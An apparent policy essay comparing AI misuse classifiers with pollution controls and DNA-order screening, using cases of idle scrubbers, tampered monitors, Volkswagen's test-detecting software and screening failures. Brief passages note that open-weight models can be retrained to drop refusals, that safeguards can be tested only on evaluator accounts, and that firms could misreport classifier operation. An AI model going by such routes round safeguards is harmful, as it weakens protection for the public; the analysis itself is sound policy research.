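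The current test gives a less certain answer. It measures emissions rather than money, but at a carbon price of €30 a ton, its threshold of 0.2 is equivalent to 0.6% for cost share multiplied by trade intensity. That product is between 1.5% and 3.7% for Anthropic's older classifiers, depending on how much of its computing was inference, and between 0.2% and 0.6% for the newer probe system. The older classifiers would therefore qualify, while the probe system would be at or below the threshold. At €90 a ton, the equivalent threshold would be 1.8%, and even the older classifiers might not qualify.

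Trade intensity may also be a poor guide to whether an AI firm would leave. It counts exports, which can be high because a country is an especially good place to make something, as Martin and colleagues illustrate with Swiss watches. An American AI developer may likewise have many foreign customers because of the researchers and investors around it, which would be a reason to stay.

They found that trade with developing countries, including China, predicted vulnerability much better than trade in general. Competition from those countries seems closer to the threat AI firms face, since Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. But trade statistics would miss much of this competition. If a European company cancels its Claude subscription and runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers instead, it pays the developer nothing, so the model doesn't show up in recorded imports.

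## Do firms switch off controls they have already installed?

Firms have often switched off pollution controls they had already bought, either when running the equipment cost more than the penalty for leaving it off or when nobody could tell whether it was on. This is the closest parallel to removing a classifier, because in both cases the firm saves only the running cost.

### Idle scrubbers in China

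*China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009) reports that the share of China's coal power capacity with sulphur scrubbers rose from 10% at the end of 2005 to 48% two years later. But in April 2007, after inspecting power stations, China's environmental regulator announced that fewer than 40% of scrubbers were running reliably and continuously.

Running a scrubber cost about 15 yuan (roughly $2) per megawatt-hour on average, mostly for limestone and electricity. A plant that left its scrubber off had to pay a fee for the sulphur dioxide it emitted, but in 2007 that fee was only about 5 yuan per megawatt-hour for coal with 1% sulphur.

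The government also paid plants to run their scrubbers. Power from a plant with a scrubber sold for an extra 15 yuan per megawatt-hour. This premium had covered new plants since 2004 and all plants since June 2006, and it made scrubbing slightly profitable, according to *Air Pollution Control Policies in China*. But a plant could collect the premium with its scrubber off if nobody checked.

In the inequality from the first section, s is 15 yuan, and g is zero because customers get the same electricity either way. A plant caught with its scrubber off would lose the premium and pay the fee, a total of 20 yuan. Running the scrubber was therefore cheaper only if the chance of getting caught was above 75%.

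The real chance was surely much lower. Many plants had a bypass duct, intended for breakdowns, that let exhaust skip the scrubber. Many could also bring an idle scrubber to full power within half an hour, which was fast enough if they knew inspectors were coming. Plants in Jiangsu province reported running their scrubbers more than 90% of the time between 2006 and June 2007, but later checks put the figure at about 60%.

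In July 2007 the government required plants with scrubbers to install monitors that sent readings to the authorities in real time. It also reduced the premium for plants that ran their scrubbers less, down to zero for those that ran them 80% of the time. Plants below that level paid a fine, which rose to 75 yuan per megawatt-hour if the scrubber never ran.

| Yuan per megawatt-hour, coal with 1% sulphur | Before July 2007 | After |
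|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the scrubber | 15 | 15 |
| Premium lost if caught | 15 | 15 |
| Emissions fee if caught | 5 | 5 |
| Fine if caught | 0 | 75 |
| Chance of detection that makes running it worthwhile | 75% | 16% |
| Share of time Jiangsu's scrubbers ran | 62% (May) | 97% (July) |

A scrubber cost about twice as much to run on coal with 3% or 4% sulphur, but even then a 26% chance of detection was enough to deter firms from switching it off under the new rules.

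The running cost was the same in May and July, so its share of the plants' total costs can't explain the change. The monitors and the fine were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. Xu, in *China's unexpected mitigation of SO2 emissions in the 11th Five-Year Plan*, credits both stronger incentives and a greater likelihood of getting caught. The premium alone was clearly not enough, because Jiangsu's scrubbers were still off more than a third of the time after plants had been receiving it for at least 11 months.

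The 97% figure probably overstates the plants' performance, because it comes from monitors on their own chimneys. In 2008 the authorities caught three plants that had capped the sulphur readings their monitors could report. Zhang (2012) concluded that scrubbers ran less than the rules required, removed less sulphur when they did run, or both.

### Checking the monitors by satellite

In July 2014 China lowered the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' monitors with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not alter. It used 35 plants that were far enough from other power stations for the satellite to detect a change.

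| | New limit (old limit 400 mg per cubic metre) | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 plants | | −36.8% | −18.3% |
| Less polluted regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Most polluted regions | 50 | −51% | About zero |

(Karplus and colleagues measured these changes in logarithms, which makes large falls look somewhat larger than they were.)

The satellite measured all the sulphur dioxide within 35 kilometres of a plant, including emissions from factories and homes. It would therefore show a smaller fall than the plant's monitors even if every monitor was accurate. But this doesn't explain the difference between the regions, because the plants made up just over 80% of the surrounding power capacity in both. The most likely explanation is that some plants under the strictest limit falsified their readings.

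The evidence is not conclusive, because 35 plants is a small sample and satellite readings are noisy. Plants in the strictest regions also reported breaking the new limit about half the time, so many of them were not hiding their failure. Still, a tighter limit gives plants more reason to cheat, because complying costs more while tampering with a sensor costs the same as before. An AI firm that reports how often its own classifier runs, and how well, has a similar opportunity to misreport.

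### American plants that let their controls idle

Power companies in the United States openly and legally switched off controls for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The equipment sprays ammonia or urea into the exhaust, where a catalyst helps the chemical turn nitrogen oxides into harmless gases. In the eastern states with a permit market for summer emissions, the number of coal units with this equipment rose from six in 1998 to 250 in 2014.

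As in the EU's carbon market, a plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted, so it could either run its controls or buy more permits. Regulators knew what each plant emitted, so p in the inequality was close to 1 and F was the price of the permits.

In *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, McNevin (2016) found that plants used their controls less and emitted more after the permit price fell below the cost of the ammonia or urea alone. The Ozone Transport Commission, a body of northeastern states, examined a smoggy day in July 2015 and found that many coal plants were running their controls badly or not at all. If every coal unit operating in the region that day had performed as well as in its best past summer, emissions would have been 184 tons lower.

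The table shows what it would cost to get these controls working again, according to EPA's *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2016).

| What the plant pays for | Average cost per ton removed | Cost that about 90% of units don't exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia or urea, and catalyst, for a control that is already partly running | $670 | $800 |
| Everything needed to restart an idle control, including power and labour | $1,000 | $1,400 |

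These figures are the nearest thing to a measured defection point. If permits cost less than about $1,000 a ton, the average plant saves money by leaving its control off. A plant that has to keep the equipment on for some other reason can still weaken it, by spraying less of the chemical or not replacing worn catalyst. For the average plant that becomes worthwhile below about $670. EPA put the cost of the chemical alone at $400 to $500 a ton, so McNevin's comparison implies that permits were selling for less than about $500, well below both thresholds. (EPA calculated its figures from engineering formulas rather than from plants' accounts, so the threshold for any particular plant is uncertain.)

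A plant's threshold doesn't depend on how much the control adds to its total costs. EPA analyzed two hypothetical plants, one that produces a lot of nitrogen oxides before treatment and one that produces little. The table converts EPA's figures into costs per megawatt-hour, assuming both plants burn the same amount of fuel and permits cost $1,000 a ton.

| | High-emission plant | Low-emission plant |
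|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control per ton removed | $750 | $1,800 |
| Nitrogen oxides removed per megawatt-hour | 5.6 lb | 1.2 lb |
| Cost of the control per megawatt-hour | $2.10 | $1.08 |
| Cost as a share of revenue, if power sells for $40 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Permits saved per megawatt-hour | $2.80 | $0.60 |
| Cheaper choice | Run it | Switch it off |

The plant that switches off its control pays half as much for it as the other plant does. The control removes so little pollution that the plant can replace it with 60 cents' worth of permits. The other plant spends 5.3% of its revenue on its control but keeps it running because permits would cost even more.

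American power plants' emissions rose again in 2025. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions rose at most of about 210 coal plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 18% across all power plants and by 24% at coal plants that President Trump had exempted from stricter rules on mercury and other toxic pollutants (summarised in SEJ's *Power Plant Pollution Rose Last Year, Green Group Analysis Finds*). The exempted plants may have run their scrubbers less, or they may just have burned more coal.

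### Volkswagen's software

Like the power companies, Volkswagen cut back its use of pollution controls it had already installed, but it did so in secret. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* explains that the software recognised the driving pattern of the official test and ran the engine in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides low, then switched to a different mode on the road. Many of the cars had a device for trapping nitrogen oxides, which the software turned down outside the laboratory.

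Volkswagen had considered a better system that treats the exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea, but rejected it because of the cost. Unnamed company insiders told the motoring site Carsales that it would have added about $400 to the cost of each car, or 1.6% of the price of a $25,000 car. Their figure is a reasonable guide to what honest compliance would have cost, but it doesn't show what Volkswagen saved by turning down the trap, because the company never fitted the AdBlue system to these engines.

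A proposed American settlement would have paid Volkswagen owners $5,000 to $10,000 per car, eWeek reported, far more than the $400 per car saved by cheating. Counting only that compensation, cheating is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 4% to 8%, depending on the size of the payment. Volkswagen also faced fines, repairs and lost sales, so the true break-even chance was lower.

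The risk may have looked that small for years, because the software passed every official test. Then researchers from West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation used portable equipment to measure emissions while driving. They reported the gap between laboratory and road results to regulators, who investigated (Warranty Week, 2015). The cheating became public in September 2015, more than six years after the first of these cars went on sale.

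The people who made the decision may not have weighed the penalty. Volkswagen said that its development division modified the software and that its management board didn't know the change was illegal in the United States. The board had an obvious interest in this account, but if it is true, the people who avoided the $400 were not the ones who would answer for the fines.

Other car makers' diesels also did better in the laboratory than on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation tested 15 European diesel cars in 2014. All 15 met the emissions limit in the laboratory, but 14 exceeded it on the road. Engineers can produce this result without software that detects the test, by setting a car's emissions controls to work well only under test-like conditions, such as certain temperatures. In a large English lawsuit against car makers, claimants alleged about 40 different ways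 of defeating the rules. According to the judgment (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), only about seven allegedly detected the test as Volkswagen's software did.

Firms may also weaken a control to make a product more convenient for customers. Drivers expected to refill the AdBlue tank no more than once a year, so cars with small tanks had to use less AdBlue and emitted more nitrogen oxides. In 2019 the European Commission accused BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen of colluding to keep the tanks small. An AI firm similarly trades some protection for convenience when it loosens a classifier to reduce false positives.

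The equivalent of a road test for a classifier would be to send dangerous requests from an ordinary customer account, without the developer knowing that the account belongs to a tester. A test on an account set up for evaluators would show only that the classifier works on evaluator accounts.

### Truck owners who removed the filters

Customers sometimes remove controls themselves. EPA (2021) estimated that owners and garages had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, or around 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. Over their lifetimes, those trucks will emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides.

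EPA's 2020 count of diesel trucks with tampered emissions controls is probably too low, because it covered only certain pickups in cases the agency had investigated. Some of the tampering was already ten years old by then. EPA (2023) reported an estimate by a member of its enforcement staff that tampering could affect as many as 40% of all diesel trucks, including those with only some of the controls removed.

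These owners had already paid for the controls when they bought their trucks, and then bought a device to remove them. According to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, they wanted better mileage, more power or a different look. Removing the controls therefore improved the product, which makes the owners' gain more like g than s. The risk was small. Federal law bans both tampering and selling the devices, but retailers advertised them openly online and often escaped penalties because EPA had limited resources for enforcement.

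Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer has no way to check.

### Controls that ran at a loss

If every operator had compared only the cost of running this equipment with the price of a permit, far more of it would have stood idle. Permits were cheap for much of the period from 2009 to 2015, but in at least three of those seven summers, more than half of the American coal units with nitrogen-oxide controls emitted no more than 0.076 pounds per million Btu of fuel, below the 0.10 that EPA treats as full operation. Other rules probably explain part of this. Commenters told EPA that some units also needed the equipment to meet mercury limits, so switching it off would have cost them more than the price of a permit.

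Chinese plants ran their scrubbers about 60% of the time before July 2007, although few managers can have thought they had a 75% chance of getting caught. After the rules changed, one very profitable plant stopped generating for several weeks because its scrubber was broken, even though it would have made money by carrying on and paying the full fine. But the state owned almost all of these plants, and a manager caught cheating could lose their job. Managers might well shut down a profitable plant to avoid that risk, since the profits belonged to the state.

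Truck owners had no such career to protect, yet on EPA's figures between 60% and 85% of them left their controls in place. Some presumably objected to breaking the law or to polluting, while others may never have thought about disabling them or wanted to pay for the device. The same mixture of conscience and inertia would probably keep some AI firms running their classifiers when doing so was unprofitable.

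Safeguards kept on by only some AI developers would protect the public less than scrubbers kept on by only some power stations. If 60% of power stations run their scrubbers, the country avoids roughly 60% of the sulphur that scrubbers could remove, but an attacker blocked by 60% of AI developers can still go to the others.

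## Did DNA suppliers keep screening orders when rivals did not?

The main companies that make DNA to order have screened for dangerous sequences since 2009 or earlier, mostly without being legally required to, and none is known to have stopped to save money. But some of their rivals have never screened, and in a 2023 test nearly every supplier shipped DNA from a pandemic virus. DNA screening is a closer parallel to AI safeguards than pollution control is, because in both cases the harm would come from a rare attack and a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

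### How screening works

Scientists send a supplier a genetic sequence and receive the matching DNA, which they use to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. In 2002 a team in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that someone could make a virus without first having a sample of it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

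Suppliers use software to compare each order with a database of known sequences. If the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen, the order goes to an expert, according to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. The expert can accept the order, ask for more information about the customer, or reject it. Suppliers also check customers' names against government lists. When an order contains DNA from a controlled pathogen, they verify the customer independently and ask what the DNA is for.

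Like Anthropic's newer classifiers, this system has a cheap first stage that passes suspicious cases to a more expensive second stage, but for DNA the second stage is a person.

### A cheaper standard

In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, and reported that many DNA suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Seven suppliers formed a group that summer to coordinate screening, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

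By 2009 a group of German suppliers was completing a code of conduct that required experts to review orders flagged in screening. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a cheaper and faster standard, in which software alone would check orders against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used. GeneArt and DNA2.0 withdrew the proposal within about two months. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules required expert review.

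This is the clearest known attempt to save money by weakening DNA screening, and it failed even though no law prohibited it. But GeneArt and DNA2.0 had announced their plan publicly, whereas a supplier that quietly gave its reviewers less time for each order would have attracted no critics.

### What screening costs

Suppliers seldom disclose what they spend on screening. The main published discussions of its cost give no figure per order, but they agree that ambiguous orders are the expensive part. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) report in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that most of the cost of checking sequences comes from these orders, which need a highly trained person's judgment. Diggans and Leproust (2019), who both worked at Twist Bioscience, one of the largest suppliers, say in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that this generally takes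 someone with a PhD in bioinformatics.

An expert takes as long to review a cheap order as an expensive one, so screening makes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. DiEuliis and colleagues warned in 2017 that companies risked "becoming uncompetitive" if they screened orders.

A rough calculation shows how large the share could be. In 2026, Twist Bioscience listed shorter gene fragments at 7 cents per base pair (one "letter" of DNA), so a fragment of 1,000 base pairs cost $70. Suppose an expert who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order, so each review costs $50. The last column shows the share if DNA cost ten times as much.

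| Orders needing expert review | Average review cost per order | Share of a $70 price | Share of a $700 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.50 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 20 | $2.50 | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| 1 in 10 | $5.00 | 7.1% | 0.71% |

The review costs and rates are invented, and DiEuliis and colleagues noted that nobody knew how many orders suppliers flagged. Still, a cost of a few per cent is plausible for cheap DNA if suppliers flag orders fairly often.

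Free software and better databases have held down the cost of screening. Suppliers can now use several free screening tools, including a system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019. Better databases can reduce the number of ambiguous orders. Many false alarms arise because a pathogen's genome includes genes for routine cell functions that aren't dangerous by themselves. In 2024 the US government narrowed its definition of a worrying sequence to exclude such genes.

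*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) describes screening as a relatively small part of operating costs for makers of specialised DNA, whose products are difficult and expensive to produce. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed said the biggest burden was not knowing what counted as adequate screening. Suppliers didn't know how much to spend, and when an order was flagged, scientists lost time because they didn't know what documents to provide.

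Hovde and colleagues were arguing for mandatory screening, so they had a reason to make it sound cheap, while Diggans and Leproust wanted public money for better databases and had a reason to emphasise the expense.

### Who screens

The consortium grew from five companies in 2009 to 11 in 2017, and later to more than 40, according to slides from Twist Bioscience. If the cost of screening had been making suppliers leave, membership would probably have fallen as DNA got cheaper.

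The share of the market that screens has apparently changed much less. In 2017 the consortium's members had about 80% of the market. In January 2026 Hovde and colleagues reported an expert estimate that 20% of orders still went unscreened, which looks like the 2017 figure subtracted from 100%. Most of the new members may have been small, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate. The consortium's market share is also a crude measure of screening, because some suppliers outside the consortium screen too.

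Coverage may be worse when measured by the number of companies. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. An attacker needs only one willing supplier, so the number of companies that don't screen may matter more than their sales. Consortium members warn each other about seriously worrying orders, but suppliers outside the consortium don't receive the warnings.

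Diggans and Leproust thought that the cost of building a screening system strongly discouraged companies with thin margins or few orders. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology firms were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. Only one supplier there had declared that it met the US government's screening standard, although others belong to the consortium. The shift to China shows that some buyers care about price, but Chinese suppliers may be cheaper for reasons unrelated to screening.

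Belonging to the consortium is also weak evidence of good screening. To join, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that members don't have to be tested again.

### The MIT test

In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers by ordering DNA containing fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told the US Senate that 36 of the companies shipped it. Together they sent enough to make the virus three times over. Neither the researchers nor the suppliers broke any law.

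Consortium members did little better than other suppliers. DC Journal reports that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped the DNA, which means 24 of the 25 others did too.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Its account is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's testimony that the buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments.

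If the consortium is right about the customer, the test is weaker evidence that a stranger could have bought the DNA. The researchers also lightly disguised their orders, so the test doesn't show how companies handle ordinary ones. Epstein and colleagues say that standard screening should flag an undisguised order for this virus. But the consortium's reply implies that a company could follow the rules and still ship the DNA. In that case, the members failed because the standard allowed the orders, not because they skimped on screening to save money.

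Cost may still have influenced the standard. When the US government wrote its first screening guidance in 2010, some people asked for a broader method that would flag every close match instead of only the closest. Officials rejected it partly because it would have taken much more expert time and partly because they thought it was technically infeasible.

In 2025 Twist and IDT, another large supplier, worked with Microsoft and others on a study showing that AI-designed sequences could get past some screening tools. The team also helped develop a software fix, after which the tools flagged 97% of the dangerous orders.

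### A rule for every supplier

Esvelt told the Senate that the consortium had asked Congress to regulate its industry. Large American suppliers have since endorsed a law covering the whole US market, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (November 2026). Their support fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a deadlock. But suppliers that already screen would also gain if their rivals had to pay for screening, so their support doesn't prove that they are worried about an attack.

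In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council, an industry trade group, opposed a state bill on screening DNA orders because it wanted a federal rule instead of a patchwork of state laws. The bill's sponsors withdrew it.

Governments moved slowly, and until late 2026 they relied mainly on voluntary guidance.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary |
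| US framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal research money | Due to start in April 2025; withdrawn in May 2025 |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | DNA suppliers | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| US Senate bill, January 2026 | All suppliers to US customers | Not passed |
| US policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal research money | Fully in force from October 2027 |

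American suppliers had no clear federal screening requirement for about 18 months after the 2024 framework was withdrawn. President Trump had ordered a replacement by August 2025, but it arrived 15 months late, and researchers were unsure which rules applied in the meantime. Hovde and colleagues found in January 2026 that many suppliers were still screening. This is only weak evidence that they would screen indefinitely without a rule, because they had reason to expect a new one.

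The November 2026 policy is much stricter than the framework it replaced, which let suppliers declare their own compliance. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and use screening systems verified by a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their controls. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

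The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them still has little reason to pay for screening. According to its preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. NTI points out that a future president can change the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

The Senate bill would close the gap by covering every supplier to American customers. It would also require audits, as well as tests in which people pose as attackers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill followed in August 2026, but Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November. The EU proposal would also legally require screening, whether or not the buyer had public funding.

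Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that under a screening rule for sales in the United States, foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep access to American buyers. American suppliers have a majority of the world market, which suggests that a foreign company would have much to gain from selling in the United States.

### Did cost weaken screening?

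The suppliers that adopted screening seem to have kept it. The history by Epstein and colleagues describes no company that gave it up, and the consortium has revised its rules several times since 2009, mostly to make them broader or more specific. A member could have weakened its screening without anyone noticing, though, since members didn't have to retake the entry test.

Falling DNA prices gave these companies a growing reason to stop screening, but stopping was also risky. A 2004 American law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a prison sentence of 25 years to life. It defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. They also worried about lawsuits, and that a single attack would damage the whole industry's reputation. Some had begun screening partly to persuade the government to write sensible rules. In the inequality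 from the first section, p was small for most of these risks, but F and r were large enough for a careful company to keep paying s.

Cost is a better explanation for the suppliers that never started screening. A new company with thin margins would have had to pay for a system that most of its customers didn't ask for, and it had less reputation to protect. But nobody has published what these companies would have had to spend, so we can't tell whether 1% of revenue was enough to deter them or whether it took 10%. Some may also have thought an attack too unlikely to worry about.

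## Does regulation pay for itself through innovation?

Regulation usually doesn't pay for itself for the firm that has to comply. Pollution rules have pushed firms to invent cheaper ways of complying, but the savings have rarely covered the cost. If misuse safeguards paid for themselves, AI firms would have no reason to drop them. Classifiers have become much cheaper, but there is little evidence that they make money.

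### Porter's $10 bills

Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that a well-designed environmental rule can save a firm more than it costs to comply. Pollution is often material that a firm has paid for and thrown away, so a rule that makes managers examine their waste can lead them to savings. Economists usually assume that a firm would already be polluting less if that were profitable. Porter and van der Linde replied that firms miss many such savings because managers have limited attention and incomplete information, and organisations resist change.

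Firms clearly do miss some savings. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that companies reported to Green Lights, an EPA energy-saving programme, paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies hadn't made them before joining. (Green Lights was voluntary, so it doesn't show that firms need a law to find such savings.)

Porter and van der Linde describe the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure because its plating works had violated its discharge permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water and saved more than $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, waste disposal and laboratory fees. The purified water was 40 times cleaner than city water, so the plating improved and Robbins had fewer rejects.

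The table compares Robbins with two of their other cases.

| | Robbins (plating) | 3M (tablet coating) | Dow (chemicals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the new process | $220,000 | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of the control equipment it made unnecessary | About $500,000 | $180,000 | Not given |
| Yearly saving | $115,000 | $15,000 | $2.4 million |
| Time for yearly savings to repay the cost | 1.9 years | 4 years | 5 weeks |

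The last row leaves out the control equipment because the firms wouldn't have needed it without a rule. Dow had clearly missed a profitable opportunity, and Robbins probably had too, although some of its savings were on disposal costs that environmental rules may have caused. 3M's case is weaker because most of its savings came from avoiding equipment that only regulation would have made it buy.

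### The economists' reply

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such savings were special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. As summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they argued that a few firms were bound to have gained, given that the United States had hundreds of thousands of regulated firms. They also contacted Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited. Officials at all four said environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company, whatever it had saved in particular instances.

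National figures were similar. Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the government estimated the offsetting savings at less than $2 billion. That estimate may be too low, because a firm can measure the cost of a scrubber more easily than the benefits of a redesigned process. But the true savings would have to be more than 50 times the estimate to cover the cost.

Porter and van der Linde's broadest evidence came from a study of 29 chemical plants, which found that only one of 181 changes made to prevent waste raised costs. But the plants presumably chose changes that looked worthwhile, and managers mentioned waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation.

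Shaw and Stroup, in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, accept that the individual success stories are true. They compare the general argument that regulation pays for itself to an old theory about unions. According to that theory, higher union wages would shock managers into becoming efficient enough to cover the expense, but unionised firms turned out to have lower profits.

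Porter and van der Linde had stronger support for their claim that forecasts exaggerate the cost of complying. Pulp and paper makers had predicted a cost of $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. Analysts expected early permits for sulphur dioxide to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more, but they sold for $170 to $250. The forecasts had assumed that nobody would find a cheaper method. These examples show that innovation made regulation cheaper than expected, but not that it made regulation profitable.

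Their remaining defence was that American rules were badly designed and stifled innovation. This claim was hard to test because few rules of the kind they wanted existed.

### Three versions of the claim

Much of the argument was about what Porter had claimed. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer distinguished three versions of the Porter hypothesis.

- The weak version says that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, such as cheaper ways of complying. The firm may still be worse off. If it was already making as much profit as it could, a new constraint can't raise that profit.
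- The narrow version says that only certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2009), in *New Insights on the Porter Hypothesis*, state it as a comparison, in which flexible rules encourage more innovation than prescriptive ones.
- The strong version says that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying, because firms had been missing profitable opportunities.

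Only the strong version would remove the incentive to defect. The weak version makes s smaller in the inequality from the first section, while the strong version makes the whole left side negative, so a firm would lose money by dropping its safeguard even if nobody punished it.

### More innovation

The evidence for the weak version is fairly good, though the effects are mostly small. Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending rose by about 1.5% soon afterwards. They found no detectable change in the number of patents and couldn't tell whether the extra research was useful or an expensive distraction from other work.

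Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini (2015), in *Environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found almost the reverse in 17 European countries between 1997 and 2009. A 10% rise in pollution-control spending went with 0.3% to 0.9% more patents a year or two later, but had no consistent effect on research spending. An industry's pollution-control spending may partly reflect how innovative it already is, so they made a second estimate that predicted each industry's spending from that of other industries in the same country. The effect on patents after one year fell to about 0.1%, and in some versions the effect after two years was negative.

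Both studies counted all of an industry's innovation, which makes it hard to detect a change in the small part that concerns pollution. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, looked at low-carbon patents separately. They used the EU carbon market's rules on which plants it covers to estimate the market's own effect. The market increased low-carbon innovation at regulated firms by as much as 10%, without reducing those firms' patents for other technologies, and had no effect on patenting at other companies. This is the best evidence for the weak version, although a patent count doesn't measure how much money an invention saves.

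### But not more profit

The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured how much factories produced from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. They used nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993, and the same differences in strictness between counties that Greenstone had used to study where polluting industry grew. If regulation had made managers more efficient, polluting plants should have become more productive when their county came under strict rules.

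Productivity at the regulated plants fell by 2.6%. Greenstone and colleagues thought this figure underestimated the loss, for two main reasons. They had to measure output by revenue, so a rise in prices could hide a fall in production. The plants that suffered most may also have closed and dropped out of the data. Correcting for both problems raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year, which was 8.8% of manufacturing profits. Rules on carbon monoxide were an exception and seemed to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries.

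Porter could fairly object that he had other rules in mind, since regulators mostly told plants which equipment to install, which leaves little room for invention. But Rubashkina and colleagues found no effect on productivity in European industries that spent an average of 3.6% of value added on pollution control. Similarly, the German firms that received fewer free carbon permits became more energy-efficient but didn't sell significantly more.

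Lanoie's team tested both parts of the argument together. According to Rubashkina and colleagues, it found that environmental innovation prompted by regulation improved business performance in seven mostly rich countries. But *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) reports that this gain was smaller than the direct cost of regulation, so the net effect was negative.

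*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was that regulation had no statistically significant effect on competitiveness. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms, industries or plants, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive.

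But a gain for a country isn't necessarily a gain for the firms that bear the cost. Porter and van der Linde themselves mention Scandinavian suppliers of paper-making equipment that won foreign customers with cleaner bleaching technology. The AI equivalent would be a company that sells classifiers to developers. That company's success wouldn't stop a developer from cancelling a subscription to save money.

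A rule can be worth having even when it costs firms money. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that environmental regulation raises production costs and lowers productivity, but that its benefits to society appear much larger than the cost of compliance. Most of those benefits, such as longer lives, go to people outside the firm.

### Cheaper classifiers without a law

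Within about a year of describing its first classifier system, Anthropic had cut the computing its classifiers needed by more than 95%. This looks like an example of the weak version, but regulation can't have been the direct cause, because no law required Anthropic to run a classifier.

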